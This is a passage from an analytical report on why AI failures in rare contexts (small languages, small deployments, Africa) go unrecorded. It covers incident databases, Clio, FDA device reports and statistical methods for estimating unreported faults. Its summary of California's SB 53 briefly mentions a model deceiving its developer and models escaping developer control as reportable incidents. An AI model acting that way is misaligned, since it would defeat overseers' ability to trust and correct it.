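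YouTube may really have had a worse problem outside English. It introduced measures against "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, in the United States and other English-speaking countries first, and took more than two years to announce that they applied in all its markets. But each rate depends on both how often volunteers saw a bad video and how readily they reported one, and Mozilla acknowledges that reporting habits may differ between cultures. The assistants judged that only about 12% of the reported videos should be removed or no longer recommended, so most reports reflected a looser idea of regret.

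The project covered large languages better than small ones. The highest reporting rates were in Brazil, Germany and France, and Mozilla left countries with too little data out of its comparison. At 17.5 reports per 10,000 videos, a country whose volunteers watched 1,000 videos in total would produce about two reports on average, too few for a useful comparison.

Most people who signed up to report problems didn't report any. Mozilla counted 37,380 volunteers in 190 countries who installed the extension, but the reports came from 1,662 people in 91 countries, about 4% of the volunteers. Some of the others may have seen nothing they regretted, but recruiting people in a rare context probably won't by itself produce many reports from it.

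Outsiders could not confirm that the findings led to any change. YouTube responded publicly, but Dai and colleagues note that it never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Developers also hold records of conversations that nobody complained about. Staff couldn't read millions of them, and users would rightly object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic addresses these problems with a system that uses Claude to summarise conversations and sort them into groups.

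Clio starts with a sample of conversations, a million in one analysis. A model writes a short English summary of each, leaving out names and other identifying details. Another program converts each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into a fixed number of groups, placing each in the group whose average is closest to it. Claude titles each group after reading some of its summaries, then arranges the groups into broader categories. The researchers estimate that this costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

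Before analysts see the results, Clio discards every group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then reads the descriptions of the remaining groups and removes any that contain private information, including anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Without a minimum group size, an analyst who saw that three people in a small town had asked about the same rare disease might work out who they were. But the minimum also hides whatever went wrong in their conversations. If it were 50 accounts (an invented figure), a context that made up 1 in 100,000 of all conversations would contribute about ten conversations to a sample of a million, and Clio would never display it.

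Rare uses can disappear even without a minimum. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so a handful of unusual ones will often end up in a large group nearby. Questions in Yoruba about pesticide doses might be grouped with thousands of requests for gardening tips, and the group's title would describe the gardening tips. The summaries also omit proper nouns, so if an answer is dangerous only in a particular town or for a particular ethnic group, its summary would not name that town or group.

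Anthropic drops the minimum sizes for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. These investigations have uncovered networks of automated accounts producing spam. Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless say that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The investigations they describe also look mainly for users who break the rules. In one of them, Claude scored conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (explicit threats or illegal activity), so a polite exchange containing wrong medical advice could easily score 1.

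Language made only a small difference to Clio's accuracy in Anthropic's tests. The researchers had Claude write nearly 20,000 artificial conversations in 15 languages and checked whether Clio could match them to 20 broad topics. It was right for 95.4% of those in English, 94.1% in Hindi and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15. Errors were about 60% more common in Georgian than in English, though still few. The conditions were favourable because Claude was sorting text it had written itself, without the spelling mistakes and mixed languages of real users. All 15 languages also have millions of speakers. The test measured whether Clio could recognise a conversation's topic, which is much easier than recognising, for example, that medical advice in Georgian is wrong.

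Analysts can see a rare context if they first select the conversations that belong to it. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic's staff used Claude to select conversations about US politics and ran Clio on only those. They could do the same with all conversations in Georgian, and the main uses of Claude in that language would then form their own groups. OpenAI likewise defined the signs of psychosis before it searched for them. Analysts can therefore use company records to find rare problems they think to look for and common problems they did not expect, but they will probably miss a problem that is both rare and unexpected unless someone reports it.

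### Where the logs run out

Some AI use leaves no record with the developer, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer. Anthropic excludes certain organisations from Clio, including trusted ones whose agreements prevent it from keeping their data. Its published results leave out all business customers, although its safety investigations cover some of the traffic from companies that build products on Claude. Small deployments are therefore largely missing from Clio's public results. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, so a fault confined to one country would stand out only if it also had a distinctive language or subject.

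Conversation logs don't show what the user did next. Someone who follows bad legal advice and loses a case may never return to tell the chatbot. Logs contain even less about people who are affected by the system but don't use it. A patient whose doctor uses an AI to write up appointments never talks to the AI, and neither does someone falsely accused in a chatbot's answer.

Organisations that buy AI products can sometimes fill this gap. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathered clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a tool that turns spoken appointments into written notes. The clinicians had been in the room, so they could compare the note with what the patient had said. A hospital might learn from such comments, for example, that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. It could then warn its staff and ask the supplier to fix the tool.

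As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that pooled individual reports about a particular AI product. A hospital with hundreds of clinicians can do without one by collecting comments from its own staff, but a clinic with three doctors would collect far fewer and could wait years to see the same pattern.

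## What do AI incident databases leave out?

AI incident databases publish cases from around the world, but almost all of these were already public. The databases rarely include complaints that stay between a patient and a clinic, or between a user and an AI company. A clinic with three doctors could learn from other clinics' mistakes if someone published them.

### How an event becomes a record

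The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. They don't rule on whether every allegation is true.

Editors also do much of the collecting. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent in a single report, but a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

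The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, automated collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with an AI-related subject, about 1,000 a day, and language models classify each as describing an actual harm (an incident), a potential harm (a hazard) or neither. Between 10 and 30 a day are classed as incidents or hazards (the overview gives both figures). In 2026 the collection held about 18,900 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD.

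The OECD's software processes only the articles its news service supplies, whereas a human editor can decide to search the news of a neglected country. If a local paper reports that a clinic's booking system lost appointments but doesn't mention AI, the story probably gets no AI tag and never reaches the models. The OECD acknowledges that its records are probably only a subset of all incidents, and it is developing a form for public submissions.

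### Africa's share of the records

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the OECD's entries and 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of these entries involved deepfakes, scams and fraud. Both figures are far below Africa's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth, or more than 1.5 billion people, but Africans also use AI less than people elsewhere, which alone would lead to fewer incidents.

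The latest adoption figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first three months of 2026. The worldwide figure is 17.8%. African countries range from 7.2% in Rwanda to 23.1% in South Africa and average about 11% when weighted by population. About one in six people of working age lives in Africa, so the continent's share of the world's AI users is roughly

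1/6 × 11% ÷ 17.8% ≈ 10%

Even if every African country had Rwanda's rate, the share would be nearly 7%, which is still higher than Africa's share of either database.

However, this method counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT, on average, 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries, 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries, and nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. Most Africans with internet access live in lower-middle-income countries. If African countries are typical of their income groups, these ratios and rough counts of internet users imply that Africa accounts for only 3–4% of visits.

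| | Africa's share of world total |
|---|---|
| Population | about 19% |
| Users of generative AI, early 2026 | about 10% |
| Visits to ChatGPT, May 2025 | about 3–4% |
| AI Incident Database entries | 4.2% |
| OECD monitor entries | 1.3% |

The AI Incident Database has less than half the African entries one would expect from the number of African users, and the OECD monitor has about an eighth. Measured against visits instead, the AI Incident Database's share of African entries is about right, while the OECD monitor's is still too low. The case that the OECD monitor neglects Africa is therefore fairly strong, but the case that the AI Incident Database does depends on whether use is measured by users or visits.

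Both estimates of use are uncertain. Microsoft has too little data on many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and gives them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has the same rate (10.1%) as 11 other West African countries. The World Bank's data on website traffic may miss people who use AI through phone apps. The estimates depend even more on how AI use is defined. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* cites a survey that defined use much more broadly and ranked Kenya first in the world, at 97.5%, while Microsoft's figure for Kenya is 8.7%.

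The comparison also covers different periods. The incidents go back to 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and many early ones involved technologies such as self-driving cars that were rare in Africa. That would lower Africa's share of the records even if incidents there were not neglected.

AI adoption is also a poor denominator for some harms. Victims of a deepfake scam needn't use AI, and the scammer may live on another continent. For these harms, the number of people online is a better measure of exposure, and Africa has roughly a tenth of the world's internet users. For bad chatbot answers, use is the right measure, but many models do worse in African languages than in English, so we should expect more failures per use in Africa. A share of recorded incidents equal to Africa's share of use could therefore still be too low.

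Iradukunda considers the gap structural rather than a failure of the databases. Monitoring of AI harms in Africa is underdeveloped, so harms that are diffuse or occur inside less visible institutions are unlikely to become public. Iradukunda thinks this plausibly explains why deepfakes and fraud dominate the African entries. But they are prominent everywhere. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 64 concerned scams, political influence operations or sexual imagery. Journalists can find a fake video because it has to circulate to have an effect, but they can't see a wrong answer in a private chat.

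### A search of Kosovo's news

Those 148 additions also show how much a country's count can depend on whether anyone looks for incidents there. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, then working backwards through the local news to find earlier incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 new records, about one in ten, concern Kosovo.

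The first 122 of the new records include all 15 of the Kosovo cases but only three whose titles refer to an African country or its leaders, although Africa has about a thousand times Kosovo's population. Those three concern a South African policy paper with fictitious references, a blackmail conviction in Egypt, and fake videos of Ghana's president. Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

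Before the search, someone could easily have concluded from Kosovo's low count that little had gone wrong there. Low counts for many African countries may be similarly misleading, although Iradukunda notes that the database already scans African news and fact-checking services. An equally thorough search of one African country's news would help separate incidents the editors missed from those local journalists never reported.

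All 15 Kosovo records are about fake or manipulated images and videos, and none describes an AI product that failed its user. Searching local news can therefore add new places to a database without adding new kinds of harm.

### Languages and companies

Every report in the AI Incident Database was in English until August 2022. McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. They considered the worst translations too unreliable, so the site itself was at first available only in English and Spanish. Nearly three years later, Richards and colleagues found that the reports still came almost exclusively from English-language media. Accepting reports in a language seems to have had little effect until someone searched for them.

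Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, for February to April 2026, describes scams that an English-only record misses. The same kind of scam can work in many countries, but it often needs someone local people trust. In Albania, a fake video used an emergency physician and a journalist to sell a "miracle" cream. In Kosovo, a similar video used a cardiologist to sell a treatment for high blood pressure. Few people outside those countries would recognise them, so foreign newspapers have little reason to cover the scams. Atherton found several such cases by searching news and fact-checks from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe.

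Large companies are prominent in the records. Richards and colleagues listed 16, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Tesla, and found that at least one of them was the developer or deployer (the organisation that puts the system into use) in 35% of incidents. Among incidents where one organisation had both developed and deployed the system, the figure was 68%.

This isn't good evidence that small deployments are neglected. These 16 companies run some of the world's most popular search engines, social networks and chatbots, so they may well account for more than 35% of all AI use, in which case their products have fewer recorded incidents per use than everyone else's. The other 65% of incidents include some involving police forces, government agencies and anonymous makers of deepfakes, so they can't be treated as a count of small deployments. To find out whether small products are missing,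 researchers would need to classify incidents by how many people use the product, which the news reports seldom give.

The interests of a few people can also affect which incidents are recorded. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that tries to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports on police use of AI, so the team's interest may partly explain why there are so many of these cases.

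### Kinds of harm

Richards and colleagues point out that the media tend to report incidents that are surprising or controversial. This can help a rare user whose case is strange enough to be reported, but it makes dull failures less likely to be covered, even when they affect many people. News interest also shifts over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's records into 14 themes and finds that some have received a declining share of coverage. We can't tell from the coverage alone whether those harms became less common.

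The editors may struggle to record an ordinary failure even when they hear about it. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, give the example of machine translation, which can fail many people separately in much the same way. Recording every case would fill the database with near-copies, but a single entry would hide how many people the fault has affected. The editors proposed listing such cases as "variants" of a known incident. A fault in a language with few speakers could then have its own entry or be one variant among hundreds, depending on how similar the editors considered it to the fault in English.

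Some harms don't show up in any individual case. If a recommendation system makes public debate slightly worse for millions of people, no single user can point to an injury. Paeth and colleagues say the database accepts such incidents, but that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

Incident databases do include a few failures in unusual contexts. In February 2026, an apparently AI-generated alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a patient on dialysis. Extra fluid can be dangerous for people whose kidneys don't work, and a clinician intervened. An automated phone line at Washington state's Department of Licensing failed to provide Spanish to callers who asked for it. In both cases, someone present could recognise the mistake.

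### When reporting is compulsory

If the main problem is that incidents don't become public, a legal duty to report them might help. The United States has had one for medical devices for decades. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

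In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI.

The 98% figure for four devices doesn't match the study's own table, which divides the 943 reports among 20 types of device. The four types with the most reports account for 776 of them, or 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated, since a machine that identifies microbes accounts for 319 and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total.

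A second study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), found reports for only 36 (5.2%) of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023.

The few devices with many reports are not necessarily more dangerous than the rest. Babic and colleagues caution that the manufacturers of these devices may be more diligent about reporting. Nobody knows how often each device is used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. People with diabetes may use a glucose monitor several times a day, which gives it many more chances to fail than a specialised scanner has. Many of the reports about the monitor also described users' mistakes, such as testing with an expired cartridge.

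A lack of reports also does not show that a device is safe. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, and 26 of those 40 had no reports of harm or malfunction. In some of these cases, the manufacturer may have found a fault before it hurt anyone, and a few recalls concerned matters such as missing warnings on a label. But a regulator who relied on reports alone would have seen no sign of trouble in most of the recalled devices. A patient-monitoring platform in the study by Babic and colleagues had only two reports, and both were about its failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

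All 943 AI reports also lacked the location of the event, as did 90% of reports on medical devices in general. 73% of the AI reports didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% overall. Nobody could tell from these records if an AI device worked well in large hospitals but badly in rural clinics. Testing before release is unlikely to supply this information, because only 31 of the 691 official summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave the demographic characteristics of the people in the tests.

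Some AI faults don't count as malfunctions. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result is enough to show it, because even a correct 80% estimate means a 20% chance that the patient is healthy. The fault becomes clear only when someone compares many predictions with what happened.

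This is especially hard in a small deployment. Suppose a clinic has five such patients. If the device were accurate, four of them should have the disease on average, but there would be about a 6% chance that two or fewer did. A clinic that saw only two cases would therefore have some reason to suspect the device but little proof. Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. They have no reason to report it as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never hear about the problem.

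### New duties to report AI incidents

Recent American laws that require AI companies to report incidents mainly cover catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

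These thresholds would miss almost all the harms this report covers. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong pesticide doses in a small language, and over a year 60 farmers in 60 villages fall seriously ill. California's law would treat these as 60 separate events, each far below the threshold. Even if all 60 fell ill at once, the event wouldn't qualify, because the law covers only catastrophes involving such things as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models escaping their developers' control. The law also applies only to developers of frontier models, so the company that built a clinic's booking assistant has no duty to report anything under it.

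The thresholds make sense for laws meant to prevent catastrophes. An agency that received a report of every bad chatbot answer would have trouble finding the few reports that warned of a catastrophe. But because of these thresholds, a low number of reports is no evidence of how well AI serves rare users.

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes one person's death, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The main duty to report falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, including small providers. A single death in a low-traffic context would therefore meet the threshold if the system counted as high-risk.

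This duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty will probably have little effect until then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

Even the European threshold excludes a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to everyone who writes in Yoruba, unless someone is seriously harmed or the difference breaks the law. It also generally requires harm to have happened, whereas the FDA's rule includes malfunctions that might cause harm if they happened again. Of the 943 reports on AI medical devices, 857 described malfunctions, so a rule limited to injuries and deaths would have captured only about a tenth of them.

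A provider also can't report harm that it never hears about, or that nobody connects to its product. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to be missing even when reporting is mandatory, because companies may not have kept the relevant records or may not know how a customer altered the system. These gaps are most likely in small deployments, where the developer of the model and the supplier of the finished product each know only part of what happened.

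## How can anyone tell a safe context from a silent one?

A low count of reports, such as Africa's in the AI incident databases, could mean either that the AI works well there or that its failures go unreported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), cautions that none of its counts measure how often agents fail. The counts mostly reflect who publishes. One research site supplied the largest share of the records, and companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked.

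Besides the number of reports, however, it matters how many people report the same fault, who they are, and how often a report describes something new.

### What duplicate reports reveal

City governments have the same problem with residents' complaints about fallen trees. Liu and colleagues proved that the first report of each incident isn't enough to solve it, so their method also uses the later reports of the same incident. The first report shows that the incident exists. From then on there is certainly something to report, so the speed at which other people report it reveals how readily residents report such things:

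reporting rate = duplicate reports ÷ total time observed

The researchers count duplicate reports of each incident from the first report until the city inspects or repairs the damage, or until a fixed limit, which was 100 days in the main analysis. For all incidents of the same kind, they divide the total number of duplicates by the total time to estimate the reporting rate. If reports arrive at a steady average rate, the average wait for the first report is one divided by that rate, so the city can estimate this delay without having observed it.

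The observation period may end early because several calls have brought an inspector sooner, but it must not be set to end just before the second report. If it always ended then, it would never include a duplicate, however keen residents were to report.

In an invented example, two regions each have 40 reported incidents. The city observes each incident for an average of 50 days, which gives 2,000 incident-days per region. Region A produces 100 duplicate reports and region B produces 25. An incident that nobody reports goes away by itself after 60 days.

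| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Incident-days observed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Duplicate reports | 100 | 25 |
| Reports per incident per day | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Average wait for a first report | 20 days | 80 days |
| Share of incidents never reported | 5% | 47% |
| Estimated true number of incidents | 42 | 76 |

The chance that 60 days pass without a report is *e*^(−60 × rate), which is *e*^−3 (5%) in A and *e*^−0.75 (47%) in B. The 40 known incidents in each region are therefore about 95% of the total in A and 53% in B. B has nearly twice as many incidents as A, even though the two regions look identical in the city's records.

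The estimate is much less certain for B. Chance variation in the number of duplicates alone would put B's total between about 60 and 105, compared with 41 to 44 for A. The totals also depend on how long unreported incidents last, which nobody observes. If they lasted 30 days instead of 60, the estimates would rise to 51 for A and 128 for B.

### Trees in New York and potholes in Chicago

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees between 2017 and 2020, and to over 900,000 requests to Chicago's transport and water departments. Among incidents of similar type and risk, people in downtown Manhattan reported about three times as fast as people in Queens. On average, Manhattan as a borough was about twice as fast as Queens. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens, while the first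 report of a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens.

In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Allowing for population density changed these patterns little. Reporting speed also varied widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, but some of its links with residents' characteristics differed from those in New York.

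Simpler measures would have misled the city. Neighbourhoods with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates. Counting duplicate reports without allowing for time would also have been misleading. The average incident drew 1.12 reports in Manhattan and 1.31 in Queens, but inspectors typically reached Manhattan incidents in about two days and Queens incidents in five or six, which left less time for duplicates in Manhattan.

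The researchers checked their estimates using data from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Most of the damage happened within a few hours, so the true reporting delays were roughly known. The researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' predicted and actual average delays had a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect). For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method therefore seems good at comparing kinds of incidents or places, but poor at estimating how long a particular tree had been down.

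### Why AI failures fit badly

The calculation assumes people report independently, as strangers who pass the same fallen tree usually do. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs or food poisoning, where the people affected probably talk to one another. A bad chatbot answer is even more private, because usually only one person sees it. Even with street trees, the researchers' preferred model treated about two-thirds of incidents as able to draw only one report.

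A developer could count each underlying fault as one incident, instead of counting each bad answer, since many users may encounter the same fault. But someone would then have to decide which reports are duplicates. If a chatbot gives wrong doses for two pesticides in Yoruba, that could be one fault or two. Yoruba speakers would look willing to report faults if the developer counted one, because more of their reports would be duplicates, and reluctant if it counted two.

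Incident databases group reports of the same event, but newspapers copy one another, so ten articles aren't ten independent observations. Mengesha and colleagues also found that the databases sometimes merge closely related events into one record or include stories about a general pattern.

Publicity causes a further error. When a complaint about a popular chatbot spreads online, more people report the fault because they have read about it. These duplicates make the reporting rate look higher than it was before the publicity, so the method underestimates how many faults nobody reported. Obscure products rarely get such publicity, so comparing them with popular ones would be unreliable.

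AI faults also lack clear dates. A developer may update a model without knowing which faults the update removed, whereas a city knows when its inspector arrived. Some harms involve no single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, argues that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot are probably under-counted for this reason. All the incidents became public through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company, and none included a child's own account.

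Even with good records, reports from a rare context might come in slowly only because few people use the AI there. To find out whether those users are unusually reluctant to report, a developer would need to know how many of them encounter the fault each day.

The method should work better for faults that many people see in the same form, such as a mistake in a public AI-generated summary. Liu and colleagues suggest using it for software bugs on GitHub, which might help small deployments built from open-source code.

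### Comparing who reports with who uses the system

A developer who knows who its users are can look for groups that report more than their share of problems. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that does this as reports arrive. It needs each group's share of all users, called the reference rate. The person running the test chooses a multiple, β, and the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that a group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users.

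Anyone who checks after every report will sooner or later see a group over-represented by chance. One version of the test avoids these false alarms by treating each report as a bet. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5, so the threshold is 15% of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets each time that the next report will come from this group. In a simplified version where the gambler always stakes the same share of the money, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and every other report multiplies it by 0.85.

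If the group supplies 15% of reports, the gambler breaks even on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, raising an alarm at $290 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

Now suppose the group supplies 30% of reports, three times its share of users. The gambler will reach $290 after roughly 80 reports, 24 of them from the group. A much rarer group, with 0.1% of users and 0.3% of reports, is over-represented by the same factor, but the gambler will need nearly 10,000 reports, 29 of them from the group. The test needs about as many reports from the rare group as from the common one, but they take far longer to arrive. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be expected to identify the larger of two equally over-represented groups first.

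An alarm means that a group reports more than its share of problems, but its members may just complain more readily. To draw a conclusion about harm, the researchers have to assume a limit on how much more readily any group reports. If no group makes more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmful event, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The reports can't show whether the assumed limit is right.

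The limit guards against false alarms from groups that complain readily, but it doesn't help detect harm to groups that rarely report it. If a group suffers harm twice as often as average but is half as likely to report it, the group will supply its expected share of reports and never trigger an alarm. Raval found a larger gap than this in fraud complaints between heavily Black neighbourhoods and those with no Black residents.

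### Vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues ran their test on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. With β set at 2, the betting version identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Other versions and values of β identified the men between 22 February and 20 April. Studies later confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

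The result is promising, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had government figures on who had been vaccinated. Even these didn't combine age with sex, so the researchers estimated the share of vaccinated people who were, say, young men by multiplying the share who were young by the share who were men. AI companies may know which languages their users write in, but they seldom know who has a disability or a rare illness.

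In the mortgage test, the researchers looked for groups in which people with healthy finances were refused loans unusually often. They used records of about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders in 2019, and simulated the complaints because there were none to analyse. On average, the betting version needed about 400 to 640 reports with β at 1.2, depending on who was assumed to complain, and about 4,600 to 16,400 with β at 1.8.

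The groups that this version identified first did have a problem, since their rate of wrongful-looking refusals was 1.65 to 1.98 times the average. A faster version did badly in one simulation where people with poor finances complained the most. The groups it identified first had a rate only 1.05 times the average.

The researchers also left out every group that made up less than 0.1% of applicants. This sensibly kept the number of comparisons manageable, but it means the mortgage results provide no evidence about the rarest groups.

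### How many faults remain undiscovered?

If a search keeps turning up the same faults, it has probably found most of the common ones. If nearly every report concerns something new, there are probably many more to find. Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot it. The Good-Turing estimate is

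share of future failures caused by undiscovered faults ≈ faults seen exactly once ÷ all failures recorded

Suppose testers record 200 failures of a chatbot in Bengali and trace them to 60 different faults, 40 of which they saw only once. Dividing 40 by 200 gives an estimate that about one in five future failures would come from a fault nobody has recorded. If only four faults had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 2%. These are shares of failures, so the testers would still need the overall failure rate to know how many uses go wrong.

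Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend this estimate to developers deciding whether a program is ready for release. They call it an upper bound because it overstates the risk on average, but any single estimate can still be too low. When they simulated a program with 20 equally common faults and 25 recorded failures, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure only 53% of the time.

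The estimate is less reliable for rare contexts because their samples are small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same estimate to AI errors, quotes a bound on how far off it can be. With 95% confidence, an estimate from 10,000 recorded failures is within about 5 percentage points of the truth, but the bound for one from 200 is 36 points. The estimate's actual error will usually be smaller, but a developer with 200 recorded failures can't be sure that it is.

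The estimate also requires a record of every time someone encounters a fault. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that public bug lists don't provide this, because they list most faults only once, however many people encountered them. A bounty that discourages duplicate reports has the same effect, and would make almost every known fault look rare. Automatic crash reports would work better, but they would miss errors that don't cause a crash, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose.

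A low estimate for a whole product can hide a serious problem in a rare context. If undiscovered faults cause 1% of all failures, every one of those failures could be in Bengali. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas consider it an advantage that their method gives little weight to faults behind an obscure menu, since few users will encounter them. That makes sense when deciding whether to release the whole product, but assessing rare contexts requires a separate estimate for each one.

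### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the total number of faults by comparing two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals. As *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. With faults, the calculation is

total faults ≈ faults found by the first team × faults found by the second team ÷ faults found by both

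Suppose one team finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and both find 12 of the same faults. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 faults, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all faults, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

This works only if the searches are independent and every fault has the same chance of being found. Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, 40 in English and 60 in other languages, and both teams test only in English. The first team finds 30 faults and the second finds 28, with 21 found by both. The formula gives 30 × 28 ÷ 21 = 40 faults. The teams have found 37 between them, so they would conclude that only three remain, when 63 do. The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way, because testers who use only English will soon see the same faults repeatedly.

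Medical researchers face a similar difficulty. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, describes how an official who knows of a death can lead another to record it. The two lists then overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimated total is too low. The study cites a warning that researchers can't directly test either assumption behind such estimates.

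*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third can show whether the first two are independent. For AI, these might be red-teaming, user reports and incident databases. But a third source won't help find problems in Bengali if it also has little coverage of that language.

The formula can instead give too high a total if searchers avoid the areas that others search, because their lists will then overlap very little. Bug hunters who are paid only for new faults have a reason to search this way.

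### Testing a silent context

All these methods need reports or known faults. If a context has produced none, there are no duplicates to count or lists to compare, so the only way to assess it is to test the AI there.

If *n* random tests of an AI produce no failures, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 tests without a failure support a claim of "below 1%". This is because, if the AI fails in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance that *n* random tests all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 tests would all go well no more than about 5% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) reports that drug regulators recommend this rule and advise against using voluntary reports to state how common a side effect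 is.

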